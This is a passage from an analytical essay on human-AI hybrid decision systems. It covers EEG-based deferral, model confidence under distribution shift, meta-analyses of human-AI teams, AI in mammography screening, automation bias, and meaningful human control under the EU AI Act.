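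Deferring more pictures made the system less accurate. When it deferred 40%, its balanced accuracy was 90.4%, only half a point above the model's. By the same formula, the decoder's lead over the model on that 40% averaged about one point. If the decoder led by 14 points on the least certain fifth of pictures, it must have trailed by about 12 on the next fifth. The model's confidence was lower on that second fifth than on the remaining 60%, but it still classified those pictures more accurately than the decoder did.

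A designer should therefore stop deferring to the person once the model would do better on the next picture. The model's uncertainty isn't enough to find this point, which also depends on how well the person would do. Computer scientists have developed training methods that account for the expert's abilities. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 work on deferral to a single expert.

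The system could also combine the two scores on the deferred pictures instead of discarding the model's. With suitable weights, this should prevent the loss on the second fifth, where the model's scores were still useful.

The system also doesn't check the decoder's confidence in its answer. *BrainFocus* (2026) describes one that does. It uses EEG to predict what kind of object a person saw, then crops the picture to that object before a vision-language model answers a question about it. If the decoder's confidence is too low, the model receives the whole picture instead. A deferral system could similarly ask for a longer look when the model and the decoder both have low confidence.

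### How much the EEG contributed

Yang and colleagues report a headline gain of 4.56 points, from a baseline of 88.00% to 92.56%. (Their results for different deferral shares include a slightly higher figure, 92.80% when 20% of images are deferred.) Their model scored 89.92% without brain signals, so better training accounts for 1.92 points of the headline gain and deferral for the other 2.64.

The paper's highest figure, 95.6%, came from one person at that person's best setting, with 30% of the pictures deferred. The best result from eight people and several settings will usually be partly luck. When 40% of the pictures were deferred, the system performed worse than the model alone for three of the eight people, and for a fourth it only matched the model.

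The pace of the experiment also weakens the case for using EEG. Pictures appear once a second, with at least three fillers between doubtful ones. If 20 pictures in a set of 100 are deferred, the viewer must also watch at least 57 fillers, which brings the total to at least 77 seconds. She could view all 100 pictures at the same pace in 100 seconds. If she looked only at the 20 doubtful pictures and pressed a key for each, she could spend nearly four seconds on each one and still finish in 77 seconds.

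People can respond by hand at this speed. *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which 18 people viewed simulated street scenes at two a second and looked for anyone holding a weapon. In half of the conditions, they pressed a button for each target. Viewers in the study by Zheng and colleagues did the same even at ten pictures a second.

Yang and colleagues did not test people's ordinary, deliberate answers, so their experiment shows complementarity only between the model and the decoded EEG. A person answering deliberately might have beaten the whole system alone, and might also have been a much better partner for the model. On a separate set of validation pictures, the model was right on only 53% of the fifth it was least certain about, little better than guessing. By the formula above, someone who got 85% of such pictures right would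 add more than six percentage points, over twice what the EEG added.

It is uncertain whether anyone could reach 85%. Yang and colleagues report that people also found it hard to see the objects the model had missed. Camouflaged targets also evoked a weaker and later P300, which gives the decoder less signal. Deferral therefore tends to select images that are hard both for a person to see and for the decoder to classify.

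### The errors that never reach a person

For deferral to work, the model must rank its answers by confidence so that the wrong ones come last. Rabanser and Papernot compare real models with an ideal one that does this perfectly. If the ideal model is right about 87% of the pictures, it can keep exactly those answers and defer the other 13%, leaving no errors among the answers it keeps.

The camouflage model fell well short of this. It made 30 errors on the validation pictures, and 21 of them were in the fifth it was least certain about. The other nine were on pictures it was confident about, which a person would never have seen. The reported percentages imply about 225 pictures, of which the model would keep 180, so about 5% of its confident answers were wrong. Even a person who made no mistakes on the deferred pictures could not have raised the system's accuracy above 96%.

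All nine of these confident errors were false alarms, which Yang and colleagues say people can easily spot. Every object the model missed was in the fifth of images deferred to people, who also struggled with them. So in this small set of pictures, deferral sent people the hard errors but not these easy ones. With fusion, a person would have seen the false alarms.

A similar share of errors went undetected in a larger test with easier pictures. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten familiar categories, such as ships and frogs. The network made 708 errors on 10,000 new pictures. Setting aside the 15% of pictures with the least confident answers still left about 174 errors, a quarter of the total. The result comes from one network trained once, but the test favoured it because the pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

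Engineers often calibrate a model so that, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. This doesn't necessarily improve the choice of pictures to defer, because if the adjustment lowers every score without changing their order, the least certain fifth still contains the same pictures. Rabanser and Papernot tested the most common method, temperature scaling, which can change the order slightly. It made the confidence scores much more accurate but hardly improved the choice. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because this can move a wrong answer down the ranking.

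Calibration matters more when the system defers every image below a fixed confidence level, rather than a fixed share of images, because an overconfident model will then defer too few. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that the model can defer more images when conditions deteriorate, provided that its confidence falls along with its accuracy.

### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

When satellite and aerial pictures degrade, a classifier's confidence often falls less than its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures at five levels of severity. The classifiers were right 84% of the time on clean pictures, 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest level, where cloud covered the whole picture. Almost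 all of them became overconfident.

Setting aside the 10% of pictures the models were least confident about improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit shrank to zero as the damage increased. For a few models, setting pictures aside then slightly lowered accuracy, because the answers they set aside were right more often than the ones they kept.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. When 85% of the answers are wrong, discarding a tenth of them raises accuracy only from 15% to about 17%, even with a perfect ranking. But the rankings also got worse. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far each fell short of a perfect one, averaged over every possible share of deferred pictures. On clean pictures, the shortfall was roughly a quarter of what a random ranking would give at the same average accuracy. It rose to about half at the middle level of cloud and 70% at the highest. So the models'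 confidence still carried some information on cloudy pictures, though much less than on clean ones.

Models trained on satellite imagery were more prone to confident errors than models trained on ordinary photographs, though both were equally accurate on clean pictures. An army therefore can't assume that a specialised model's confidence will be a better guide to its errors. But the corruptions were artificial, and the researchers adapted only the final classifier, so fully retrained models might behave differently. The study also didn't include human participants. An analyst could probably do little with a picture entirely covered by cloud, even if the model passed it to her.

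The problem also occurs outside simulations. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection model on tissue slides from a hospital that was not represented in the training data. The model became worse at choosing which cases to defer, and they describe models in this situation as "over-confidently wrong". This may be because models rely on fine patterns that change with the equipment or the weather. The training method in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters out fine detail to discourage this.

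*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes in the data, such as new scanners, patient populations and locations. Models that started from a large pretrained network had much better calibrated confidence than models trained from scratch, and combining three such models improved calibration further. For single models, including some unrelated pictures of textures when adjusting the confidence scores also helped. But methods that improved calibration in new conditions often worsened it in familiar ones.

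These results make deferral more promising than it would be with older models. They don't show that confident errors have become rare, because Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration, not how well the models ranked their errors.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest replacing the model's stated confidence with a check on whether its internal representation of a picture differs from those it formed in training. Gogulapati tried a basic version of this on familiar pictures. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for ordinary confidence, and combining the two was worse than using confidence alone. But the check is mainly meant to detect unfamiliar pictures, and he did not test it on any.

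Designers can also have a person check a random sample of the answers the model is sure of. Suppose the model is sure about 10,000 pictures and wrong about 5% of them. A check of 200 would find about ten errors. If the model were then used on new terrain and its error rate rose to 20%, the same check would find about 40, even if the model's confidence had not changed. The designers would learn that the error rate had risen, but nearly all of the 2,000 errors would remain in the results.

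## Hybrid decisions without brain signals

Fusion and deferral can both be done without electrodes. In most hybrid systems, a person looks at the machine's output for as long as she needs before answering, and researchers have tested this arrangement far more often than any brain-reading system. If it already produces better decisions than the person or the machine alone, a brain signal is worth adding only if it offers something more, such as speed. Otherwise, a brain signal might help by avoiding whatever goes wrong.

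### Worse than the better one, on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. This gave 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

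*g* = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

On average, people and AI together scored lower than the better of the two alone. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. Compared with people alone, the combination scored 0.64 higher, or 6.4 points on the same test. An organisation that only compares its staff with and without AI can therefore see a clear improvement and miss that the AI would have done better alone.

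When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). It did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

One experiment used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy for different tasks. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%.

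If people and the AI made their errors independently, and advice mattered only when exactly one of them was right, people must have sided with the right answer in about 86% of those cases to reach 90% accuracy on the birds. By the same estimate, they sided with the right answer in about 60% of those cases on the reviews, where always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%.

The fusion formula assumes the best weights, but in these experiments each person had to choose the weights for each case. When a person makes the final decision, premise 3 has tended to fail where premise 1 fails.

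The results also varied by type of task. *g* was −0.27 on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 on creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended. The figure for creation tasks came from only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two figures was significant. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) classes spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as decision tasks, and summarising posts and generating images as creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task. Image search is a decision task, the type with the worse results.

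An average over such different experiments is a poor predictor of how any single system will perform. The researchers estimated that almost 98% of the variation between results came from real differences rather than sampling error. Few of the experiments tested the designs most likely to work, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

### Replies and newer evidence

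*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* attributes the meta-analysis's poor results for human–AI combinations to the design of the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the combination slightly outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.12), and in the rest it did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

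This objection is reasonable, since people can't learn when to trust an adviser without finding out when the adviser was right, but the evidence for it is thin. The 0.30 figure is based on 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in the work hybrids are meant for, where an analyst who misses a hidden missile site may never find out.

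In the newest synthesis, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). For this synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read experiments with generative AI, and the October 2026 release covers 420 papers. The results don't support the idea that the problem was already fading as AI improved, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

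The same three researchers produced both syntheses, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's score alone. But the two syntheses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence for their shared findings. The newer one also found better results where the person and the AI divided the work, which favours deferral over having both judge every case.

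### Breast-cancer screening

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, but breast cancer screening provides evidence from clinics. The task is much like image search, because radiologists look for a small, rare target in a large number of pictures. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammograms independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

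The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist for most women, but it never cleared anyone by itself. If workload means the number of readings, the 44% reduction implies that about 88% of the examinations were read by only one radiologist.

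*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which kept two readers for every woman screened. One or both readers could use software that labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone read them and provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read such an examination without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed her where the AI had found something, and she had to accept or reject it.

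| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study; radiologists chose when to use the AI |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings per 1,000, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | No results in the 2025 report |
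| Reading workload | 44% lower | 57% lower if nobody had read the "normal" examinations |

Cancers that appear between screenings are the best test of whether the extra detections matter, because they include those the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that halving the number of readings for most mammograms had not made screening appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women got the all-clear in both groups.

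With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, the trial did not measure whether finding them reduced deaths.

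The same doubt applies more strongly to PRAIM, where more than half of the extra cancers were at the earliest stage, still confined to the milk ducts. Radiologists could also see the "normal" label before choosing which software to use, and some used the AI software for the easy cases and another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks support the correction, but a randomised trial avoids the problem. Several of these researchers worked for the company that sells the AI software.

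Even with these reservations, the two studies show more than any brain-reading system has outside a laboratory. They cover over half a million women in ordinary clinics. Radiologists using AI found more cancers without a large rise in recalls, and those in Sweden did far less reading.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes similar evidence for live video. In a trial with 685 patients, software highlighted possible growths while doctors examined the bowel with a camera. Doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. DARPA's threat-warning system divided the work between software and people in a similar way, but these doctors looked at the screen without having their brain signals recorded.

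None of this establishes complementarity, because no group of women in MASAI or PRAIM had their mammograms read by AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer. It reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over the following 39 months, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, and the reader 95.2%. On the bell-curve assumption, these rates give a d′ of 1.68 for the AI and 1.51 for the reader. So the AI may now be better than the reader, and people with the final say have usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better.

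### How people lower the accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

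Real screening software is wrong much less often, and no patient's health depended on these ratings, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The drop does show that expertise only partly protects against the software's errors.

A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark something. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers went through 60 examinations with and without AI. When they read alone, they caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they had the AI's marks. This was a small test with an unusually high number of AI errors. If the effect is real, it matters for image triage, where an analyst might assume an unmarked area is safe.

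People also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Similarly, a study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

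In PRAIM, an example from practice, radiologists who used the software recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had labelled "normal", and 20 of them had cancer. That is about one in 95, compared with one in seven among all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, radiologists with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those without it, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Accuracy scores cannot settle whether finding the 20 cancers justifies recalling the other 1,885 women, because that is a question of values.

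People mostly don't know when they are a better judge than the AI, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, people accepted the AI's opposing answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, of only 0.43. By these averages, people settled about 52% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, while always accepting its answer would have settled 62% correctly.

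People don't necessarily find it easier to recognize that a machine is better than they are when its advantage is larger. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez discusses, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some of them with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why doctors with access scored lower than the model alone, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

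One remedy is to collect the person's and the AI's answers separately, instead of asking people to judge the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* tests a version of this called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, decides the case when the two disagree. On all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

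But this person also rejected fewer of the AI's wrong answers, only 47%. Based on the average figures, the second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, no more than the AI would have alone. So the method recovers the accuracy people lose by mishandling advice, but it doesn't reliably improve on a strong machine.

### What a brain signal would change

A brain signal could prevent some of these mistakes. In the night-time vehicle search by Cui and colleagues, viewers saw only the pictures, so they could neither be swayed by the vision model nor overrule it. The fusion program weighted each source according to how accurate it had been, information that people in the advice experiments didn't have.

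However, these benefits come from keeping the two judgements separate and letting a program weight them, and a person can record hers by pressing a key before she sees the machine's answer. The safety net in PRAIM works this way, since the radiologist commits to a judgement before the alert appears. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a screening study in which radiologists read without knowing the AI's results. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI in that study found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. An EEG cap is worth wearing only if it gives the program information that a quick key press would not.

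A system that acts on the merged score also leaves nobody to reject the machine's wrong answers. People who had its advice to consider rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Weighing advice takes longer than the tenth of a second a viewer has for each picture when ten are shown every second. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that set off the safety net, compared with 16 seconds on those labelled "normal". They rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and accepted the other 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

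People may also lose the ability to correct a machine if they seldom practise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In bowel examinations done without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the technology and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only three months before and three months after, and had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. But an analyst whose job is to let a decoder read her reactions would get even less practice in judging what she sees than these doctors did.

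Designers can have both independence and correction if they collect a fast, separate response to every picture and then have someone examine the cases where person and machine disagree, with time to look and knowledge of both answers. The fast response could come from the EEG or a key press, but the examination has to be deliberate either way.

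## When a system acts on a signal the person has not reviewed

According to Premise 4, a hybrid system keeps human judgement in every decision that needs it. A system bypasses that judgement when it uses a person's response, or the lack of one, to decide something she has had no chance to consider. It can act on her response before she has thought about what she saw (premature action), or drop the images that evoked no response, so that nobody considers them (unreviewed discarding).

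*A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Human Performance* describes a computer that used brain activity preceding a movement to predict which way people were about to reach or look. An artificial limb could then move sooner by "bypassing the motor related procedures". This bypasses only the person's muscles if she has already decided to move, but if she is still deciding, it also removes her chance to reconsider.

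In Honeywell's missile search, an analyst examined the high-scoring areas before any action was taken. Low-scoring areas could still be discarded without review, because analysts could zoom in anywhere on the photograph but had little reason to do so where the score was low. In the worked example of 100 pictures, the fourth target would be among the 85 that the decoder did not flag.

A vision program that screens images before anyone sees them also discards some images without human review. The problem is easier to overlook with an EEG filter, because a person did see every image, though only for a tenth of a second. A commander might reasonably but wrongly conclude that an analyst had checked the whole area.

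### What a P300 leaves out

A P300 is evidence that a picture mattered to the viewer's task, but it doesn't show what she saw or why it mattered. Nobody can tell from the score whether she reacted to the shape of the launcher or to tyre tracks leading up to it.

A P300 is also not permission to act. Suppose one analyst looks for ambulances so that pilots can avoid them, and another looks for launchers so that pilots can attack them. Each produces a P300 on finding a target, but the right response depends on the analyst's orders, which are not part of the decoder's input.

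*Classification of Movement and Inhibition Using a Hybrid BCI* reports that the P300 is larger when people have to withhold a movement. A decoder might learn to distinguish this response from the response to a target, but the image-search decoders learned only to separate targets from non-targets.

Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of their own group's work, that EEG effects are often not very specific. For example, one brain rhythm weakens as mental workload rises in visual tasks but strengthens in non-visual ones. A driver who is watching the road while recalling a route could show either change. An interpretation that holds in a controlled experiment can therefore be wrong in a more complicated setting.

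### Control without constant review

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for meaningful human control. The conditions build on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone on a potent drug may not respond to reasons, and a victim of brainwashing may respond only to someone else's reasons.

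On this account, a person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also respond correctly if the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

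The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commander feels responsible but overestimates the system, nobody meets the condition.

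Neither condition requires a person to review every output. Airline pilots let a collision-avoidance system handle split-second emergencies by default, although they can override it. A pilot exercises part of her control earlier by checking that the system will let her do what she ought to do. Designers, in turn, have a duty to make that check possible.

An EEG filter meets the tracking condition better than a fixed vision program in one respect. If an analyst is told to look for ambulances instead of launchers, she starts to respond to ambulances, and the decoder may need no retraining. But the filter can detect only distinctions she makes at a glance, and she may not be able to tell that quickly whether a site is still in use.

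To meet the tracing condition, someone has to know how well the filter works for this analyst today. Zheng and colleagues showed in their recordings that a decoder that works well on the day of training can do much worse a few weeks later. A supervisor who had seen only the first day's error rates would not understand the system she was responsible for.

When a brain signal counts as a vote, it matters what the signal adjusts. In Valeriani and Poli's face-recognition experiment, the EEG changed the weight of an answer that each participant had deliberately given. When a program merges several people's raw responses with a vision model's score, none of those people has endorsed the result, and each may think the others decided it. Someone then has to know how the program weights its sources and accept responsibility for the result.

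A trigger fails the tracking condition when the right action depends on more than what the viewer noticed. Koecke's hypothetical armed vehicle would fire at a surrendering soldier if the sight of him evoked the response that triggers it. Designers can sometimes solve such a problem by simplifying the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. A trigger could likewise be acceptable where noticing something is enough to determine the right action.

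### Emergency braking

Braking to avoid a crash comes close to such a situation. In a 2011 experiment that Blankertz and colleagues review, Haufe and colleagues had 18 people in a driving simulator follow 20 metres behind another car at 100 kilometres an hour. Occasionally the car in front braked sharply, and the participants had to brake immediately. Electrodes recorded their EEG and leg muscle activity.

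The brain's response had three overlapping parts: a visual reaction to the brake light, a P300, and a signal of preparing to press the pedal. A computer detected emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier when it used EEG and muscle signals as well as pedal data than when it used pedal data alone. The researchers calculated that this would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres at 100 km/h.

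Drivers took an average of 660 milliseconds to react, according to Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, so the system would save about a fifth of that time. Haufe told Gizmag that the saving is an average over all possible detection thresholds. A system set strictly enough to avoid most false alarms might save less. The team later found the same pattern of brain responses in 20 people driving a real car on a closed track.

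Bypassing a person's judgement is not necessarily wrong. This system would brake before the driver could review anything, but the braking is brief and protects her. If she chose the system, she would also have decided beforehand, with as much time as she liked, that the car should brake as soon as she tried to, so the system would be carrying out a judgement she had already made.

On a real road, sudden braking could cause a collision with the car behind, whose driver has not agreed to that risk. Benjamin Blankertz, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a driver may prepare to brake and then decide that swerving is safer. Researchers could not yet tell from the brain signal when the driver had made a final decision.

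The experiment also compared the system only with the driver's own braking. Some cars already brake automatically, without electrodes, when their sensors detect an imminent collision. Haufe expected any product to work alongside other assistance, because false alarms could be "annoying and dangerous". For example, a car could brake early only if its sensors and the driver's brain both indicated an emergency. Blankertz and colleagues also suggest using the signal to tighten the seat belts, which would do less harm if the signal was wrong.

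Nguyen and Chung (2019) reported a larger gain in time in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*. Their detector identified ten drivers' intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before they braked, with 91% accuracy. If those drivers had reacted as quickly as Haufe's, the detection would have come only about 60 milliseconds after the emergency began, too early for a P300. The drivers may have been slower, or the detector may have responded more to the sight of the emergency than to any intention.

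An accuracy of 91% would also be far too low for ordinary driving. If the system checked once a second and wrongly detected an emergency in 9% of checks, it would brake unnecessarily 324 times an hour.

### How late a person can change her mind

The risk of acting early depends on how often people reverse a decision after their brains have begun preparing to act on it. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people can still cancel a movement at that stage. Ten people played a game against a computer. A player won a point by pressing a button with her foot while a light was green, and lost one if she pressed it after the light had turned red. The computer monitored her EEG for signs that she was about to move, and turned the light red when it detected them.

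According to Blankertz and colleagues, players could cancel the movement completely if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their leg muscles became active. If it changed later, they could not help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before reaching the button. Their brains had begun preparing more than a second before the movement, so for most of that time they could still change their minds.

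If the light turned red and the player stayed still, she might have cancelled early, or the computer might have raised a false alarm. To check, the researchers had the computer record its prediction without changing the light in 40% of the trials. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, so the computer could detect preparation that early. The researchers also found a second, independent sign of preparation in the trials where the light changed and the player didn't move, so at least some of those trials must have been real cancellations.

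The limit of 200 milliseconds is an average from a small experiment. *Probing for Intentions* cites an estimate from another method that puts the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, and Blankertz and colleagues expect it to vary from one movement to the next. They conclude that a system should not trigger critical actions this way, because it gains time by removing the person's last chance to reconsider.

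This warning applies less to Haufe's brake than it may seem, because a driver's leg muscles have probably started to work by 130 milliseconds before her foot presses the pedal. At that point she probably can no longer stay still and could at most stop partway. A detector that acted 600 milliseconds early would leave much more room for error, since she might still choose to swerve. But people in the game moved when they felt like it, and reactions to an emergency may unfold differently.

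People may also have little control over the signal itself. *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference report on the game, reported that players could not beat the computer and that voluntary control over such signals seemed "highly limited". A person can therefore cancel a movement but perhaps not the brain activity that precedes it. If a machine acts on that activity, she loses the chance to stop the action by cancelling the movement. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) argues that these interfaces need the same ability to cancel pending actions that people use when they stop at the kerb because a car appears.

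An image-search system has even less justification for acting on a signal the person has not reviewed. The players and drivers were preparing the act that the computer detected, whereas an analyst who produces a P300 has noticed something but may not intend to act on it.

### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for biometrics, employment or migration, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table compares these with what a viewer could do while a decoder reads her responses to a rapid stream of pictures.

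| Overseers must be able to | Could the viewer do this? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Partly: she may know its error rates, but her attention is on the pictures |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, but she has no time to act on it |
| Interpret the output correctly | No: the system produces the output after she has responded |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | No, unless she sees it before it takes effect |
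| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | Yes, if the button also halts any action under way |

The decoded response fails as oversight mainly because it comes before the system's output. Oversight under Article 14 concerns that output, and the response is one of the inputs used to produce it, so the viewer does not yet have a result to approve or reject.

But the overseer does not have to be the person viewing the images. A supervisor who sees the flagged images, knows the decoder's error rates and can reject its results might meet all five requirements. The Article mostly requires that people be able to intervene, without requiring them to review each case, so an EEG filter could be lawful even if nobody looks again at the images it discards.

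The rule is stricter for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Two decoded responses would be hard to describe as two confirmations. The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under the law.

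A decoded response would come closer to oversight if the system first showed its decision and then read the viewer's reaction. Blankertz and colleagues mention research on brain signals that occur when people notice an error, which might improve driving safety. A system could reasonably pause an action when it detects such a signal, if pausing is safe. It should not treat the absence of an error signal as approval, because that could also mean that the person looked away or that an electrode had poor contact.

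Article 14 does not cover the military systems that supply most of the evidence on brain signals. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Its preamble calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses, and the next section discusses that law. The same decoder might fall under the Act if police used it to find a face in a crowd, but Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice.

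Even for civilian systems, these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, postponed them from the original general start date of August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law regulates. According to the regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and procedures.

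Even when the duties apply, compliance may not guarantee much protection against automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider could warn an analyst about over-reliance, and her employer could still give her only two seconds per image.

### When review does more harm than good

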